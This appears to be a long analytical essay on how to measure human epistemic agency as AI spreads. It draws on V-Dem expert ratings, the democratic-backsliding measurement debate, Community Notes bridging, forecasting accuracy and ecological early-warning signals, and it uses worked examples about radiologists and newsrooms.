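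Suppose eight raters have a viewpoint of +1 and two have a viewpoint of −1. If we leave out μ, iᵤ and the penalties, iₙ + fₙ is the approval rate among the eight and iₙ − fₙ is the approval rate among the two.

| Note | Larger camp | Smaller camp | All raters | iₙ | fₙ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 of 8 | 0 of 2 | 80% | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| B | 6 of 8 | 2 of 2 | 80% | 0.875 | −0.125 |

Both notes have the approval of 80% of raters, but B scores much higher because it has support in both camps.

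The notes that X publishes seem to be accurate. In a 2024 paper in the medical journal *JAMA*, Allen and colleagues checked about 200 notes on Covid vaccines and judged 97% entirely accurate. But X publishes only a small share of the notes people write. The Digital Democracy Institute of the Americas reported in 2025 that more than 90% of the 1.7 million notes it examined were never published. Many of those were probably bad or redundant, but accurate notes go unpublished too. In 2024 the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, looked at 283 misleading posts about American elections for which someone had written an accurate note, and found that X had not shown the note to all users for 209 of them. X tends not to publish a true note if one camp dislikes it, and could still publish a false note if both camps believe it.

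### Who could bridge in the case of AI?

An index of epistemic agency would have to compare hospitals with newspapers, 2015 with 2030, and countries where everyone uses AI with countries where few people do. For each comparison, some people have experience of both sides.

Comparisons over time need people who worked in a profession before and after AI arrived. A radiologist who started in 2010 remembers how colleagues argued over scans that no software had marked. V-Dem's experience with historical experts suggests that she will judge today's department by different standards from someone who trained with the software, so both should rate the same transitional years. She may also have lost some of the judgment she is assessing, a problem that a historian rating 1850 doesn't have. It would help to record her ratings early and keep the evidence she used, such as recordings of case discussions,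 so that younger raters can assess the same material after she retires.

Fewer people know two professions. A medical lawyer could link hospitals with courts, and a legal reporter could link courts with newspapers, but comparing hospitals with newspapers would depend on both links. If each link is typically off by half a level, and the errors are independent, the combined comparison is typically off by 0.7 of a level. Doctors who have moved from a country with little AI to one with a lot could link the two countries, but they would have to separate the effect of AI from every other difference between the health systems.

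Each case would also have few bridge raters. An index of ten professions in twenty countries would have 200 cases and, with five raters per case, 1,000 raters. If 12% of them were bridge raters who covered 2.5 cases each, as at V-Dem, they would add 180 ratings, fewer than one per case. Direct comparisons might make bridging easier. V-Dem is investigating whether experts can say which of two countries is better even when they couldn't place both on a scale. Similarly, a legal reporter might struggle to score a court from 0 to 4 but still be able to say whether its judges or her own editors would notice sooner that their AI had started inventing quotations.

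Vignettes could fill many of the remaining gaps. Since V-Dem's don't name a country, one for this purpose shouldn't name a profession. Here is an illustration, which nobody has tested:

> *Question:* How well does this team judge when to rely on AI? (0 = very badly, 4 = very well)
>
> *Vignette:* Each member of a team decides roughly forty cases a week. Software recommends a decision on every case before anyone looks at the case. The team overrules about one recommendation in ten, and later evidence usually supports the team. When the software is unavailable, they postpone the hardest cases. Only the two most senior members can say which kinds of cases the software tends to get wrong.

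Researchers could test response consistency by copying the design by Kapteyn and colleagues. They would ask a rater to describe and score her own team, then show her that description a few months later as if it were about strangers. If she scored the strangers lower, she would be judging her own team too kindly.

Vignette equivalence would be harder to achieve. If a vignette says that a team postpones its hardest cases, an AI enthusiast may see sensible caution, while a critic may see people who can no longer do their job. The two disagree about what good judgment looks like, but in the model, the critic would count only as a stricter rater.

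### Why strictness can't explain every disagreement

Suppose that four enthusiasts and one critic rate two newsrooms:

| | Uses AI heavily | Uses AI little |
|---|---|---|
| Each of the four enthusiasts | 3 | 2 |
| The critic | 1 | 3 |
| Average of all five raters | 2.6 | 2.2 |
| Average of the two camps | 2.0 | 2.5 |

If the critic were only strict, she would still rate the first newsroom at least as high as the second. She rates it lower, which no set of thresholds can explain. V-Dem's model has no term for viewpoint, so over many such cases it would probably estimate her reliability as low and give her ratings less weight. The result would then depend on how many enthusiasts the organisers recruited, and the table shows that counting the camps equally can change which newsroom ranks higher.

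A term like fᵤ × fₙ would show that the raters were divided, and over which newsrooms, but not who was right. The camps could differ because the critics had spent more time watching people work without AI, in which case a score halfway between the two would be less accurate than the critics' own. The organisers could publish only the ratings that both camps support, as X does with notes, provided that raters didn't coordinate to pose as opponents. Readers on both sides would have more reason to trust those ratings. But the index would probably then contain the least information about the newsrooms that rely on AI most, because enthusiasts and critics are most likely to disagree about them.

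## Do expert ratings track real decline or the experts' mood?

V-Dem's model can correct for one unusually strict expert, but not for a change in standards that all the experts share. The fall in average democracy scores since about 2012 could therefore reflect worse government, gloomier experts or some of each. Political scientists have argued about this since the paper that began the dispute first circulated in early 2023. The same problem would apply to an index of epistemic agency built on expert ratings.

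### Facts that did not decline

Little and Meng (2024) started the dispute in *Measuring Democratic Backsliding* by setting expert ratings aside. They call an indicator objective if qualified experts with the necessary information would all give the same answer. The winner's share of the vote is objective by this definition, but V-Dem's question about whether an election was "free and fair" is not, because well-informed people can disagree about which irregularities mattered.

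Little and Meng reasoned that if leaders around the world were undermining democracy, they should be winning more elections, since that is the main purpose of banning parties or controlling the press. They found that ruling parties have lost elections at a fairly constant rate since the late 1990s, and that winners' shares of votes and seats have, if anything, fallen slightly. Constitutional limits on leaders have not become rarer. Between 2000 and 2018, leaders who had reached a term limit tried to evade it in 60 of 234 cases and succeeded in 34, with no clear trend. The evidence on the press is mixed. Governments have jailed more journalists since about 2000, but murders of journalists have fallen since about 2008.

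Little and Meng combined twelve indicators into an index. Its worldwide average kept rising slowly after 2000, while the averages of V-Dem and Freedom House, an American organisation that also rates countries, declined modestly in the 2010s. When they weighted countries by population, their own index fell too, from about 2018, but that result depended heavily on India and China. They accept that democracy has declined in some countries, such as Hungary and Venezuela, but argue that the evidence for a major global decline is too weak.

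### Gloomier experts or subtler leaders?

Little and Meng offer two explanations for the gap between the facts and the ratings, and both could be partly true. One is that the experts' bias has changed. News coverage of democratic backsliding grew steeply in the 2010s, so experts may hear about more abuses even if leaders behave no worse. They may also judge the same abuse more harshly than they used to, or look in other countries for the problems that worry them at home. Little and Meng think this change in bias explains at least some of the gap.

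The other explanation is that leaders have switched to subtler methods, which experts notice but election statistics don't capture. Little and Meng doubt this explains everything. If leaders had become better at manipulation, they should be winning more often, and if they had switched because open abuse had become riskier, there should be fewer abuses overall.

The argument about winning is weaker than it looks, because a ruling party can get the same result as before in a less fair election. For example, a party that governs badly might drop from 50% of the vote to 45%, then win back the five points by taking control of television. Little and Meng acknowledge this possibility and say they know of no evidence on whether leaders have governed worse.

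### Why the ratings alone cannot decide

In V-Dem's model, the probability of each answer depends only on γₖ − βz, the distance between an expert's thresholds and the country's true value. Suppose that every expert has a reliability (β) of 1 and that the true value falls by 0.5. Each distance becomes

γₖ − (z − 0.5) = (γₖ + 0.5) − z

The right-hand side describes a country that has not changed, rated by experts whose thresholds have all risen by 0.5. The two situations give every answer the same probability:

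| Situation | True value | Thresholds | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 0.5 | −1, 0, 1, 2 | 7% | 24% | 38% | 24% | 7% | 2.0 |
| The country declines | 0 | −1, 0, 1, 2 | 16% | 34% | 34% | 14% | 2% | 1.5 |
| The experts become stricter | 0.5 | −0.5, 0.5, 1.5, 2.5 | 16% | 34% | 34% | 14% | 2% | 1.5 |

Recruiting more experts would only make the same percentages more precise. Bridge coders would not help either if they had become stricter along with everyone else. V-Dem's model assumes that each expert's thresholds stay the same over time, so its estimates fall whether there is a real decline or the experts have become stricter.

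To separate real decline from a change in the experts' mood, researchers need a case that they know has not changed. An anchoring vignette can provide one, because the invented country it describes stays the same as long as the text does. Suppose experts rate the same vignette every year, and both the vignette and a real country start with an average rating of 2.0. The country's average then falls to 1.5. If the vignette's average also falls to 1.5, the experts have become stricter and the country has not changed. If the vignette stays at 2.0, the experts' standards have not changed. A fall to 1.75 would mean that stricter standards explain half of the country's apparent decline.

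Detecting slow drift would take many ratings. If individual answers have a spread of about one level, researchers would need about 1,600 ratings of a vignette in each of two years for an 80% chance of detecting a shift of a tenth of a level. V-Dem has enough experts for that if it shows many of them the same few vignettes. It could choose different experts at random each year so that nobody repeats an answer from memory.

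Even perfect vignettes would reveal only a change in the experts' standards. Everyone reads the same facts about the invented country, so its ratings can't show whether experts now read more alarming news about real countries. Little and Meng cite the political scientist Christopher Fariss, who argued that human rights groups had become better at finding abuses, which made governments look worse to raters. Correcting for that requires some facts that researchers have recorded the same way throughout, which is one reason Little and Meng turned to election results.

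It would also help to know what each rating was based on. *Resilience of Democracy's Third Wave* discusses Ukraine, whose V-Dem score declined under a new government that held relatively free elections and arrested no opposition leaders. The experts may have been thinking of the breakaway regions under Russian control or the closure of Russian television channels, but outsiders can only guess. In a pilot project presented at the Australian Political Studies Association (AusPSA), a language model would gather referenced facts for each country and year, and experts would then verify and rank them.

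### Looking for traces of the bias

Knutsen, Marquardt and colleagues (2024) defended V-Dem's approach in a reply, *Conceptual and Measurement Issues in Assessing Democratic Backsliding*. They concede that the model probably could not correct for all experts becoming stricter at once. They doubt that this has happened, because V-Dem asks about specific matters, such as election violence, and defines each answer, so general pessimism would have to affect many separate judgments. They also looked for evidence of such a shift.

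If experts' mood had darkened everywhere, scores should have fallen fairly evenly. But between 2012 and 2022, 32 countries declined significantly on the Electoral Democracy Index, 11 improved and more than 100 showed no significant change. Ratings of censorship and of repression of civil society were among those that fell most often, and ratings of elections fell least often. Governments' use of subtler methods to undermine democracy can explain that pattern more easily than a uniform change in mood can. Experts' mood could still have darkened slightly everywhere, though, because a small uniform shift would leave most countries' changes too small to be significant.

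Knutsen and colleagues also checked whether experts had gone back and lowered their old ratings. Fewer than 1.4% had changed any since 2019, and those who did showed no tendency to become more pessimistic. This is only weak evidence, because an expert who becomes stricter but leaves her old ratings alone would create a false decline. They also found that yearly changes had not become more alike across countries. That test could not have detected a uniform shift, since subtracting the same amount from every country's score leaves the differences between countries unchanged.

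*Expert Bias and Democratic Erosion* (Bergeron-Boutin, Carey and colleagues, 2024) used surveys by Bright Line Watch, which regularly asks American political scientists and the public to rate democracy from 0 to 100. If alarming news made experts gloomy, those most exposed to it should give the lowest ratings. In October 2022, American democracy received an average rating of 65 from experts who did not use Twitter, 68 from those who used it but rarely posted about democracy, and 66 from those who posted about democracy every week. Experts who often answered the surveys were no gloomier than those who seldom did.

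V-Dem doesn't seem to recruit pessimists either. Experts it had invited to rate countries scored 12 of 13 countries higher than other experts did, and experts willing to take part scored all 13 higher than unwilling experts did. But V-Dem had invited only 60 of the 544 respondents. All these comparisons are between groups of experts at roughly the same time, so they might miss a shift affecting the whole profession, as Bergeron-Boutin and colleagues say. The surveys also began only in 2017, after the change that Little and Meng suspect.

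Forecasts provide an outside check because the predicted events either happen or don't. According to Bright Line Watch's *The Accuracy of Expert Forecasts of Negative Democratic Events*, the experts who rated American democracy lowest made gloomier and less accurate predictions than the others. Experts who had completed only one or two surveys were also gloomier and less accurate than those who had completed ten or more. Pessimism seems to distort some experts' judgment, but this doesn't show that pessimism has increased over time.

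In *What We Do and Do Not Know about Democratic Backsliding* (2024), Little and Meng welcomed their critics' tests but pointed out that none directly examined a bias that changes over time. They compared this to a statistical study that controls for many factors but can still miss the one that matters. Nobody had disputed that elections were as competitive as before, and Little and Meng asked why leaders who had supposedly weakened people's rights were not staying in power longer. They also complained that political scientists were accepting weaker evidence for global decline than they normally demand. V-Dem has since reported a statistically significant decline in its global average, but its calculation assumes that experts' standards stayed constant, so the result doesn't settle the dispute.

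### Can observable facts replace judgment?

A measure that everyone can reproduce may still be badly biased. Knutsen and colleagues give the example of counting a country as democratic if its name contains the word "democratic", which would include North Korea. They also point to odd results in Little and Meng's index. China has a perfect score from 1982 to 2017 because the index has only four indicators for it, all easy to satisfy. Turkey's highest score is for 1980, the year of a military coup.

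Little and Meng reply that they built the index to show global trends and had warned against using it for single countries. This is a good defence against random errors, which largely cancel out in a global average. But Knutsen and colleagues found that indicators are missing more often for countries that are becoming less democratic, so the global average probably understates the decline. However, they identified those countries using V-Dem's scores, which are themselves in dispute.

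Weitzel, Gerring and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Backsliding with Observables*, used facts without deciding in advance how much weight to give each one. They trained a machine-learning model to predict expert-based scores from 26 observable features, such as parties' vote shares and changes of government. For training, they used only scores for years before 2000, when few people were talking about backsliding. They then used the model to predict later scores from the observable features alone. If the experts' standards had changed since 2000, the published scores should drift away from the predictions.

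| Global average | 2005 | 2012 | 2017 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V-Dem electoral index, published | 0.518 | 0.531 | 0.521 | 0.494 |
| V-Dem electoral index, predicted | 0.518 | 0.533 | 0.553 | 0.542 |
| Freedom House, published | 0.586 | 0.565 | 0.555 | 0.526 |
| Freedom House, predicted | 0.607 | 0.633 | 0.652 | 0.641 |

The predictions match V-Dem's scores almost exactly until 2012. By 2022 V-Dem's average had fallen by 0.037, while the predicted average was still slightly higher than in 2012, despite a small decline after 2017. The gap for Freedom House is much larger and opened around when Freedom House reworded some of its questions and hired more analysts, so Weitzel and colleagues suspect a change in method. They conclude that "stasis" describes the world better than backsliding.

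The 0.048 gap for V-Dem in 2022 is small but larger than the decline it is supposed to explain. Gloomier experts could have caused it, and so could leaders who learned after 2000 to weaken democracy without affecting the 26 features. The method works only if the link between those features and democracy has stayed the same, and people who think leaders now use subtler tactics deny that it has. Weitzel and colleagues answer that serious restrictions on the press should eventually show up in election results. Little and Meng make the same assumption, so their agreement on this point adds little.

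The philosopher Sharon Crasnow (2025), in *Objectivity of Measurement in Political Science*, argues that the dispute mixes up several meanings of "objective". It can describe a person who keeps her feelings out of her judgments, a procedure that produces reliable results, or an account that is accurate. Little and Meng question whether the experts are detached, and V-Dem replies by describing its procedures, but users of the scores mainly want to know whether the scores describe democracy accurately.

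Since people disagree about what democracy is, Crasnow proposes judging a measure by how well its use coheres with the rest of scientific practice. She draws on the history of temperature measurement, in which scientists used the unreliable sensation of heat to develop thermometers, then used thermometers to correct the sensation. On this view, expert ratings and election statistics can improve each other, and neither has to be the final authority. But coherence guards against bias from a shared mood only if some of the measures are independent of that mood, since ten surveys of the same worried profession could agree closely and all be wrong.

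### An experiment on pessimism

*Global Trends and Expert Perceptions* (Marquardt, Pemstein and colleagues, 2025) tested the effect of mood on V-Dem's own experts. The researchers added a short optional survey to the 2024 round of ratings, and 334 of 1,681 eligible experts (about 20%) completed it. The experts rated trends over the past decade on a five-point scale from substantial decline to substantial improvement. Of these experts, 88% thought that democracy had declined worldwide, and 68% expected it to decline over the next decade.

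Among experts on the same country, those who were gloomier about the world were also gloomier about that country. Their view of the world may have influenced their view of the country, or they may have generalised from the country they knew best. To find out, Marquardt and colleagues randomised the order of the questions. About half of the experts answered the question about global democracy first, and the rest started with their own country. All of them also rated the trend in their country's restaurants, which has no obvious connection with democracy.

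| Trend in the expert's own country | Own country first | Global question first | Difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Democracy | 0.35 | 0.31 | −0.04 (−0.11 to 0.02) |
| Restaurant quality | 0.71 | 0.63 | −0.08 (−0.14 to −0.02) |

Thinking first about global democracy made experts significantly less positive about restaurants. Their ratings of democracy were also lower, but the interval includes zero, so the difference could be chance. Marquardt and colleagues conclude that experts can keep general gloom from affecting their ratings of the subject they know best. The data don't establish that, because the two effects don't differ significantly.

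The experiment was also too small to rule out a modest effect on democracy ratings. The researchers calculated that it had only a 34% chance of detecting a true difference of 0.05. For an 80% chance, it would have needed more than 500 experts in each group, about three times as many as it had.

The prime, a question meant to put experts in a gloomy frame of mind, was weak in a way that a larger sample would not have fixed. Experts learned nothing new from it, and most of them already believed that democracy was declining. Marquardt and colleagues credit Meng with raising this concern and answer that the question was strong enough to affect the restaurant ratings. But both groups had lived through the same decade of headlines, so any lasting effect of those headlines would cancel out when their averages were compared. The experiment measures the effect of prompting experts to think about global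 decline a minute earlier than they otherwise would, while Little and Meng are concerned with a change over years.

The 20% response rate is a smaller problem. Randomisation keeps the comparison fair among those who took part, but the 88% figure may not hold for those who didn't respond. The participants' past V-Dem ratings were similar to other experts', and they were no more likely to cover a declining country. The survey differed more from V-Dem's normal work in its questions than in its participants. It asked for immediate reactions to broad questions, whereas V-Dem usually asks specific questions with defined answers.

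Marquardt and colleagues also compared the survey answers with how the same experts' V-Dem ratings had changed between 2012 and 2023. An expert's view of her own country predicted these changes better than her view of the world did. They then simulated how ratings would change for the actual experts, who were mostly pessimistic, and for an equally optimistic group. On a scale from −1 to 1, the median predicted change was −0.03 for the pessimists and 0.04 for the optimists. They conclude that pessimism played a minor role at most.

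That is fair for any single country, where other influences are much larger. But those influences tend to cancel out in a global average, and the average change in these experts' ratings of the liberal democracy indicators was only −0.03. Their average view of the global trend was 0.18. If it had been a neutral 0.5, the predicted change would be about 0.03 higher (0.09 × 0.32), enough to cancel the whole decline. This relationship is only a correlation, and experts may think worse of the world because they see their own country decline. Mood could still account for much of the small global decline, but the results give little reason to doubt large falls such as Turkey's.

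### Rating judgment in an anxious time

Experts rating epistemic agency would begin when many people are already worried about AI. In the United States, polls have found more concern than enthusiasm about it. Raters who read every week about lawyers filing AI-invented citations may overestimate how much people depend on AI.

Experts' standards could also loosen over time. A radiologist who has worked with scanning software for fifteen years may accept a degree of reliance that would have alarmed her at the start. If the true value falls by 0.5 and everyone's thresholds also fall by 0.5, the ratings do not change. Nobody could tell from the ratings alone whether habit was hiding a real decline or worry was creating a false one.

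Democracy researchers can at least check election results to see whether ruling parties are winning more often. Epistemic agency has no comparable public record that goes back decades and means roughly the same thing everywhere, although tests of behaviour, such as whether people notice planted errors, could provide some of the evidence. The method of Weitzel and colleagues would also be hard to apply. They could train their model on ratings from before the talk of backsliding, but systematic ratings of epistemic agency would begin when worry about AI is already widespread.

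Replacing the experts with AI would not remove bias from the ratings. Weidmann, Faulborn and García (2025), in *Large Language Models Are Democracy Coders with Attitudes*, had two language models answer 53 of V-Dem's questions for 171 countries. GPT-4o gave lower average ratings than the experts for about 80% of countries, and Llama-3.1 gave higher ones for 97%. The models differed most from the experts on countries where the experts disagreed with each other. A constant bias would distort a trend less, so researchers could in principle use the same version of a model for decades. But Weidmann and colleagues tested only one year, and an old model's training data would not cover later events, so someone would have to choose what information about them to give it.

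The organisers of an index would do better to include repeated vignettes from the first year, because nobody in 2036 will be able to recover the standards raters used in 2026. Each vignette should state how often the software is right. Otherwise, later readers who are used to better software may assume that relying on it was sensible. The organisers could also ask raters for checkable predictions, such as what share of planted errors a hospital's radiologists will catch next year. If the forecasts grew steadily too gloomy or too cheerful, that would suggest the raters' ratings were drifting too.

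## Can indicators give warning before a decline becomes irreversible?

V-Dem's ratings can take a decade or more to show a slow decline, and by then the decline may be hard to undo. A leading indicator changes before the outcome of interest does. Democracy researchers look for early warnings by training forecasting models on past declines and working out which institutions tend to weaken first. Ecologists look for signs that a lake or forest is taking longer to recover from shocks. Both groups can learn from past collapses, but nobody has yet recorded a completed loss of epistemic agency.

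### Forecasts trained on past cases

*Varieties of Forecasts* (Morgan, Beger and Glynn, 2019) presented V-Dem's first forecasts of adverse regime transitions. V-Dem sorts countries into liberal democracies, electoral democracies, electoral autocracies and closed autocracies, and an adverse transition is a drop to a lower category. The model estimates the risk of such a drop within two years for 169 countries, including many that are already autocracies.

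A later version, described in V-Dem's *V-Forecast*, averages the risk estimates from three machine-learning methods. The researchers gave these methods more than 400 variables, including V-Dem's own scores, national income, coups and armed conflicts. To test the model, they trained it on data up to 2009 and used data from 2010 to forecast 2011 and 2012. Then they added a year of data and repeated the test.

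About 4% of the cases were followed by a transition. In test forecasts for 2010 to 2019, the model had an AUC-ROC of 0.85. This means that, given one case with a transition and one without, it would rate the first as riskier 85% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Its AUC-PR was 0.45, compared with 0.04 for guessing. Roughly 45% of its alarms were right and more than half were false, averaged over settings from very cautious to sensitive enough to catch every transition.

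The model may do worse in real time, because the researchers tested it with a recent release of V-Dem's data, in which experts may have corrected old ratings with hindsight. The two-year window is also short for a slow decline. A country can decline for fifteen years without changing category, so a warning two years before it drops to a lower one may come after most of the damage. The warning also wouldn't point to a remedy, because V-Dem says the model is too complex to show easily which variables drive a forecast.

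Later models are more specific. *2022-2023 Forecasts* (Beger, Maxwell and Morgan) gives separate forecasts for six areas, including the media, civil society and elections, and estimates the chance of improvement as well as decline. Some countries have a high chance of both, which may mean outside help could make a difference there. *Forecasting Regime Breakdown* (Djuve) describes monthly forecasts that distinguish coups from popular uprisings and other kinds of breakdown, based on a record of more than 2,000 regime changes over 230 years.

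Experts can also make forecasts directly. Bright Line Watch checked experts' predictions about 69 events that would have been bad for American democracy. The experts gave these events an average probability of 45%, but only 22% happened. They were better at ranking the events by likelihood. Of the 40 events that the median expert put below 50%, one happened, and of the 16 that the median expert put above 75%, 13 did.

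Individual forecasts had a mean squared error of 0.20, on a scale where 0 is perfect and answering 50% every time scores 0.25. Someone who answered 22% every time would have scored 0.17, though nobody knew that figure beforehand. Taking the median forecast and correcting it for pessimism reduced the error to 0.10. But Bright Line Watch seems to have worked out the correction from the same 69 events, so the correction would probably help less with new events.

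### Why most alarms are false

Serious declines are rare, so even a good warning system raises many false alarms. Here is an invented example. Each year, 2% of countries begin a serious decline. A warning system catches 80% of these, but also raises an alarm for 10% of the countries that don't decline. If it watches 100 countries for ten years, it makes 1,000 yearly assessments:

| | Decline begins | No decline | Total |
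|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 16 | 98 | 114 |
| No alarm | 4 | 882 | 886 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

Only 16 of the 114 alarms, or 14%, are correct. Catching all 20 declines would raise that share to just 17%. Cutting the false alarm rate from 10% to 2% instead would raise it to 45%.

An alarm that is right 14% of the time can still be useful, because it raises the estimated risk from 2% to 14%. A hospital that received such an alarm about its radiologists might keep a second human reader for another year. The second reader would be worthwhile if the cost were less than about a seventh of the harm prevented when the alarm is right. Switching off the scanning software would be much harder to justify, because patients would lose its benefits in the roughly six cases out of seven where nothing was wrong.

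In politics, raising the alarm can do damage. In *Alarm or Caution?*, Somer and McCoy (2026) describe how the Venezuelan opposition denounced a 2004 referendum as fraudulent and then struggled to get its own supporters to vote in local elections. The opposition boycotted the next legislative elections, which helped the president's party take full control of the legislature.

People may also disagree about whether there is cause for alarm. In 2010, Turkey's government put 26 constitutional amendments to voters as a single package. Most were uncontroversial reforms, but several made it easier to fill the courts with loyalists. Some supporters of democracy weighed the amendments one by one and voted yes, while others saw a pattern and voted no. Somer and McCoy add that the public may suspect opposition parties of raising the alarm to win power. Warnings about AI could meet the same suspicion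 if they came from a rival company or a profession whose jobs were at risk.

### Which institutions weaken first?

If institutions usually weaken in the same order, the first to weaken could serve as a warning. *Institutional Order in Episodes of Autocratization* (Sato, Lundstedt and colleagues, 2022) studied 69 declines that began in democracies between 1900 and 2021. It compared 31 V-Dem indicators of three kinds of accountability: horizontal (from legislatures, courts and other state bodies), diagonal (from the media and civil society) and vertical (from elections and parties).

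Horizontal accountability usually fell first, then diagonal, then vertical. The right to vote was among the last to decline, so someone who watched only elections would get the warning late. The recent decline in the United States fits this pattern, as Nord and colleagues describe elections there as largely unaffected so far.

Sato and colleagues inferred this order from which of two indicators was usually higher during a decline. If press freedom was above legislative oversight more than half of the time, they concluded that press freedom fell later. This inference can be wrong. Suppose oversight stays at 2 throughout while press freedom falls from 4 to 3. Press freedom is always higher, so they would conclude that oversight fell first, although it never fell.

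In a study of 69 declining democracies, the 62 that eventually broke down tended to lose three things early: oversight of the executive, the legislature's ability to investigate, and the independence of the body that runs elections. But predicting breakdown every time would have been right in 90% of these cases, and only seven democracies survived for comparison. The study also leaves out democracies that never declined, so nobody can use it to calculate the rate of false alarms, such as when a legislature loses some of its powers and nothing worse follows.

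Even the order of decline is in doubt. Nord and Lindberg (2025), in another V-Dem publication, write that leaders typically attack the media and civil society first. The disagreement may come partly from which countries each publication describes, because Sato and colleagues found that diagonal accountability fell earlier in countries with more experience of democracy. The set of cases also changed in the newer version of their study, *How Autocratization Unfolds* (2025), which covers one more year but has 63 declines instead of 69.

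An analysis in the Stanford Social Innovation Review does include stable countries, comparing the 2013 scores of countries that Freedom House later downgraded with the scores of those it didn't. Among "Free" countries, those that later declined offered notably less economic opportunity. Among "Partly Free" countries, they had weaker civil society, but their election scores gave no warning. These patterns were found by looking back at one period, and nobody knows whether they would have identified the right countries in advance. *Democratic Backsliding and Recovery* (Chong and Gradstein, 2026) reports another possible sign, a rise in political polarisation before democracies collapse.

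### Slower recovery as a warning sign

*Early Warning Signals in Ecological Time-Series* (Alvarez-Martinez and Miramontes, 2026) reviews a method that doesn't require knowing which part of a system will fail first. A shallow lake, for example, can be clear and full of plants, or murky and full of algae. As fertiliser washes in, the clear state becomes less stable until the lake turns murky. Clearing it may then require cutting the fertiliser far below the level at which it turned murky, an effect ecologists call hysteresis.

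Near the tipping point, the lake takes longer to recover from every small disturbance. This is critical slowing down. The return time is

τ = 1/|λ|

where λ describes how fast a small disturbance dies away. As the lake approaches the tipping point, λ approaches zero and the return time grows without limit.

Researchers can look for this in ordinary measurements. Let x be the distance from the lake's normal state, and suppose that a fraction a of it remains at the next measurement:

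next x = a × x + new disturbance

When a is larger, each measurement is more like the previous one, a resemblance called autocorrelation. Disturbances also accumulate, because old ones have not faded when new ones arrive. If the new disturbances have variance s², then x has variance s²/(1 − a²), which is about 1.3 times s² when a is 0.5 and 5.3 times s² when a is 0.9. So both autocorrelation and variance should rise before the lake tips, even if the average hardly changes.

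Researchers look for such a rise by calculating both figures over a window of measurements and sliding the window forward. Alvarez-Martinez and Miramontes recommend at least 30 to 50 measurements per window and report that a common starting point is a window half as long as the whole series. A series would then need at least 60 to 100 measurements, which means 60 to 100 years of annual democracy scores. V-Dem also gives a single score to any stretch in which no expert changes a rating, which removes the small fluctuations the method needs.

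The method has worked in favourable conditions. *Early Warning Signals in Ecological Time-Series* describes an experiment in which Carpenter and colleagues gradually increased the pressure from predatory fish in a Wisconsin lake. Variance and autocorrelation rose as the lake approached its tipping point. Sediment from another lake showed that, years before the lake turned murky for good, its water had switched back and forth between clear and murky.

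*Early warning signals have limited applicability to empirical lake data* (O'Brien, Deb and colleagues, 2023) reports less encouraging results from routine monitoring. *Systematically false positives in early warning signal analysis* (Jäger and Füllsack, 2019) identifies classes of systems that always show the warning signs although no transition is coming.

Some transitions give no such sign. A heatwave can push a coral reef into a different state even when the reef is nowhere near a tipping point. A system can also tip without its recovery slowing first if conditions change faster than it can adjust. Variance can rise for unrelated reasons, such as stormier weather or a new measuring instrument. Alvarez-Martinez and Miramontes add that in some systems recovery speeds up before a transition, so variance and autocorrelation fall.

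These exceptions matter for human judgment because the method assumes that pressure builds slowly compared with the time people need to adjust. AI companies release new models every few months, and each release can change people's habits at once. A better model would also change its users' scores even if their own judgment stayed the same. Scoring people without AI assistance would avoid this measurement problem, but not the problem of sudden changes in habits.

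### How often do democracies come back?

A warning is most valuable if the loss would be permanent, but many countries that lost democracy have regained it. Nord and Lindberg count 99 declines that began in democracies between 1900 and 2023. Democracy broke down in roughly 80% of them. In 46% of the 99, it broke down and later returned, and most of these declines reversed within about five years of starting.

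Many recent democratic recoveries didn't last. In *The Myth of Democratic Resilience*, Bianchi, Cheeseman and Cyr (2025) looked at countries that had gone from democracy to autocracy and back. Most of those that returned before 1994 kept their level of democracy for at least five years. Of those that have returned since then, nearly 90% did not. The two exceptions, Mali and Malawi, both stopped being democracies in the sixth year.

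Somer and McCoy use a stricter test. They find that of 25 countries that have declined since 1990, four regained their original quality of democracy and only Sri Lanka has kept it for more than five years. Bianchi and colleagues use Sri Lanka as an example of how fragile recoveries are, because a president elected on promises of reform in 2015 set off a constitutional crisis three years later. Recovery is common or very rare depending on the definition, so democracies can recover, but we can't assume they will regain their original quality.

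Conditions that protect a democracy from decline may not help it recover. In *Democratic Resilience in the Twenty-First Century*, Croissant and Lott (2024) built an index of countries' capacity to withstand threats and applied it to up to 117 countries. Countries with higher scores were more likely to avoid decline and breakdown, but the scores did not reliably predict recovery. A warning system could therefore predict a loss well but give little indication of whether it would be permanent.

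Decline is hard to reverse partly because changes outlast the people who made them. In Poland, judges appointed under the previous government obstructed the reforms of the one elected in 2023. But Poland still had plenty of judges and journalists who remembered working under the old rules. A country that recovers within a few years can call on such people, but a profession that loses a skill over thirty years may have none left.

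### What could make lost judgment hard to recover?

A small invented model shows how a skill could pass a point of no return. Let S be the share of radiologists who can read scans without software. Each year, 10% of them retire or lose the skill. Suppose that a colleague who lacks the skill needs two people who have it, one to teach and one to check the results. The yearly change in S is then

t × S² × (1 − S) − 0.1 × S

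where t is how much teaching the department does. The first part is the number who learn, and the second is the number lost.

| Teaching, t | Share who keep the skill | Time to recover from a small setback | Share below which the skill dies out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 89% | 1.5 years | 11% |
| 0.5 | 72% | 6 years | 28% |
| 0.42 | 61% | 18 years | 39% |
| Below 0.4 | 0% | – | – |

As teaching declines, recovery slows, as it does in the lake. But with a recovery time of 18 years, nobody could collect enough data to detect the slowdown from autocorrelation. The fall from 89% to 61% would be a much clearer warning, provided someone was testing people without the software.

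Suppose instead that the department stops teaching altogether. After 15 years, 20% of radiologists still have the skill, and a return to full teaching would save it. After 25 years, only 7% have it, which is below the 11% limit, so the same effort would fail. Patients might notice nothing in either year if the software worked well.

The result depends heavily on the need for two skilled people. If one is enough, the formula has S in place of S², and full teaching can bring the skill back from any share above zero. Hospitals could also hire teachers from elsewhere, use old textbooks and recordings, or have AI do the teaching. If skilled readers became scarce while hospitals still needed them, their pay would rise and more people would want to learn. Whether the loss is permanent therefore depends on the particular skill and how people learn it.

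Independent sources may be harder to replace than teachers. A hospital can check whether its software has got worse by comparing the software's output with reports that radiologists wrote before they used it. Those reports become less useful as scanners and patients change, and the software has already influenced new reports. The older reports may be the only independent evidence left for judgments that no biopsy or similar test can settle.

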